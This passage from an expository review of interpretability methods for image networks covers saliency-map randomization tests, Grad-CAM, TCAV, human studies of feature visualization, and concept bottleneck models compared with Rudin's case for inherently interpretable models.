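The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heat map, did too. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after randomization because the image is part of the product, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

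This result casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence for Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues found that people could tell which of two objects a map was meant to explain in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, but both methods fail the randomization test. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering parts of the image, and found rank correlations of 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. All three correlations are weak, and Adebayo and colleagues reject the method with the highest one.

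The results of randomization tests also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the modified tests. If a photograph contains a single object, any method that responds to visible structure will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless. Researchers still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the explanation maps of a new image transformer changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

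### Presence and effect

An explanation can depend on the trained weights and still describe a feature that the network does not use. Probes have the same weakness. Koh and colleagues point out that it is hard to test whether a concept affects the decision of an ordinary x-ray network, because nobody knows how to change the activities so that only one concept, such as a narrow joint space, changes. The probes in their study were also less accurate than the bottleneck units, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with 0.53.

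Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept affects a network's decision, on networks where they could check the answer. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks. In one, every caption was correct, and in the others some or all of the captions could be replaced with random words. The networks could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers measured their accuracy on photographs without captions to see which they used. All the networks relied more on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed these differences.

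Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV still has two weaknesses as a measure of how a concept affects a decision. It uses the gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change in activity, so removing the concept altogether could have a different effect. The direction that represents the concept may also include features that merely accompany it. If most of the striped examples show animals, the direction for stripes will partly encode animals, which may raise the score for "zebra". Repeating the procedure with new random images does not solve this, because the examples of the concept stay the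 same.

### Predicting what excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether knowing a feature helps people predict a network's activity. Participants saw images that excited one feature map of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images, 92% when they were photographs, and about as often as expected from guessing (50%) when they saw no examples. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimized images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who did not.

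The task was easy by design, because one of the two photographs activated the map extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann gave people the harder task of predicting how covering part of an image would change a unit's activity. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% without any. Simpler examples helped about as much.

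*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a repeat of the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and more training data did not make units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did slightly worse than the almost ten-year-old GoogLeNet.

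Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. For two networks, they chose the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top, but kept the examples the same. Accuracy dropped considerably with photographs as examples and was close to chance with optimized images. People had therefore learned what activates a unit most, but not how it responds to more ordinary images. In most of the networks, a layer's depth did not predict how easy its units were to interpret. The two exceptions were trained on the 400 million images, and their later layers were easier to interpret.

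These studies tested single units. Other directions, such as those found with sparse autoencoders, might be easier to interpret. Predicting a unit's activity is also a smaller achievement than predicting the network's decision, which depends on many units at once.

### Finding and correcting errors

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network did well on images from the search engine that supplied its training data, but it classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it often labelled female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to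 90%.

This is a good example of an explanation that led to a successful correction, and Grad-CAM is one of the methods that passed the randomization tests. But it is a single case, and the researchers did not compare using heat maps with searching for the fault without them. Counting the men and women in the training data would also have revealed the imbalance, although the heat maps gave the researchers a reason to count.

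Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases, and a doctor who saw this wanted the network to give that sign less importance. The example stops there, so it does not show that this change would have reduced the errors.

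Larger, more recent studies have tested people who work with a model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people to classify ten items each. One group sorted emails as fraudulent or legitimate, with concepts such as "time pressure", and another told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". The model classified eight of the ten items correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

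| Task | No help | Model's answer only | Answer and six concepts | Answer and concepts that users could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with seeing only the model's answer. It did help in one case, when the model misclassified an email. People who saw the concepts were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

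Users who could change the concepts were more likely to change wrong ones than right ones. In the sparrow task they changed only 5% of the right concepts, but also only 33% of the wrong ones. About a third of these users never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. The users who made changes may simply have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because excluding the same kind of users made no difference in the email task.

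### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we should not rely on explanations of black boxes, meaning models whose workings people cannot follow, for high-stakes decisions such as those in medicine and criminal justice. Rudin argues that explaining these models is likely to "perpetuate bad practices" and could cause catastrophic harm, and that we should instead design models that are interpretable in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable model. On this view, people should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and accept a black box only when absolutely necessary.

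TCAV and Grad-CAM are designed to explain networks that people already use. Kim and colleagues argue that switching to an interpretable model can be costly for someone who already has an accurate one. Their method, TCAV, requires no retraining, and users can test concepts that nobody thought of when the network was built. Selvaraju and colleagues want to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An earlier heat-map method required a change to the network's architecture, which increased its classification error by about 3 percentage points. Their method, Grad-CAM, leaves the network unchanged. They suggest that explanations can help people find faults in systems weaker than themselves, establish appropriate trust in systems that are about as good, and learn from systems that are better.

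The x-ray results support Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but the bird results do not. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48%. Because several species share each concept, each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, so the bottleneck model depended less on the background.

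However, a concept bottleneck model only partly meets Rudin's demand. Users can inspect its last step, but an ordinary deep network predicts the concepts, so they can see that the model detected a bone spur but not why. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to investigate how bird models predict concepts, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. They caution that the saliency methods may have caused this. Explaining the concept predictions therefore poses the same difficulties as explaining any other trained network.

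The bottleneck also requires people to agree on the concepts and label them before training. Radiologists already grade arthritis by signs such as bone spurs, so x-rays suit this method well. Whether an email creates time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, and people classified the emails no more accurately when they changed such concepts than when they left the concepts unchanged.
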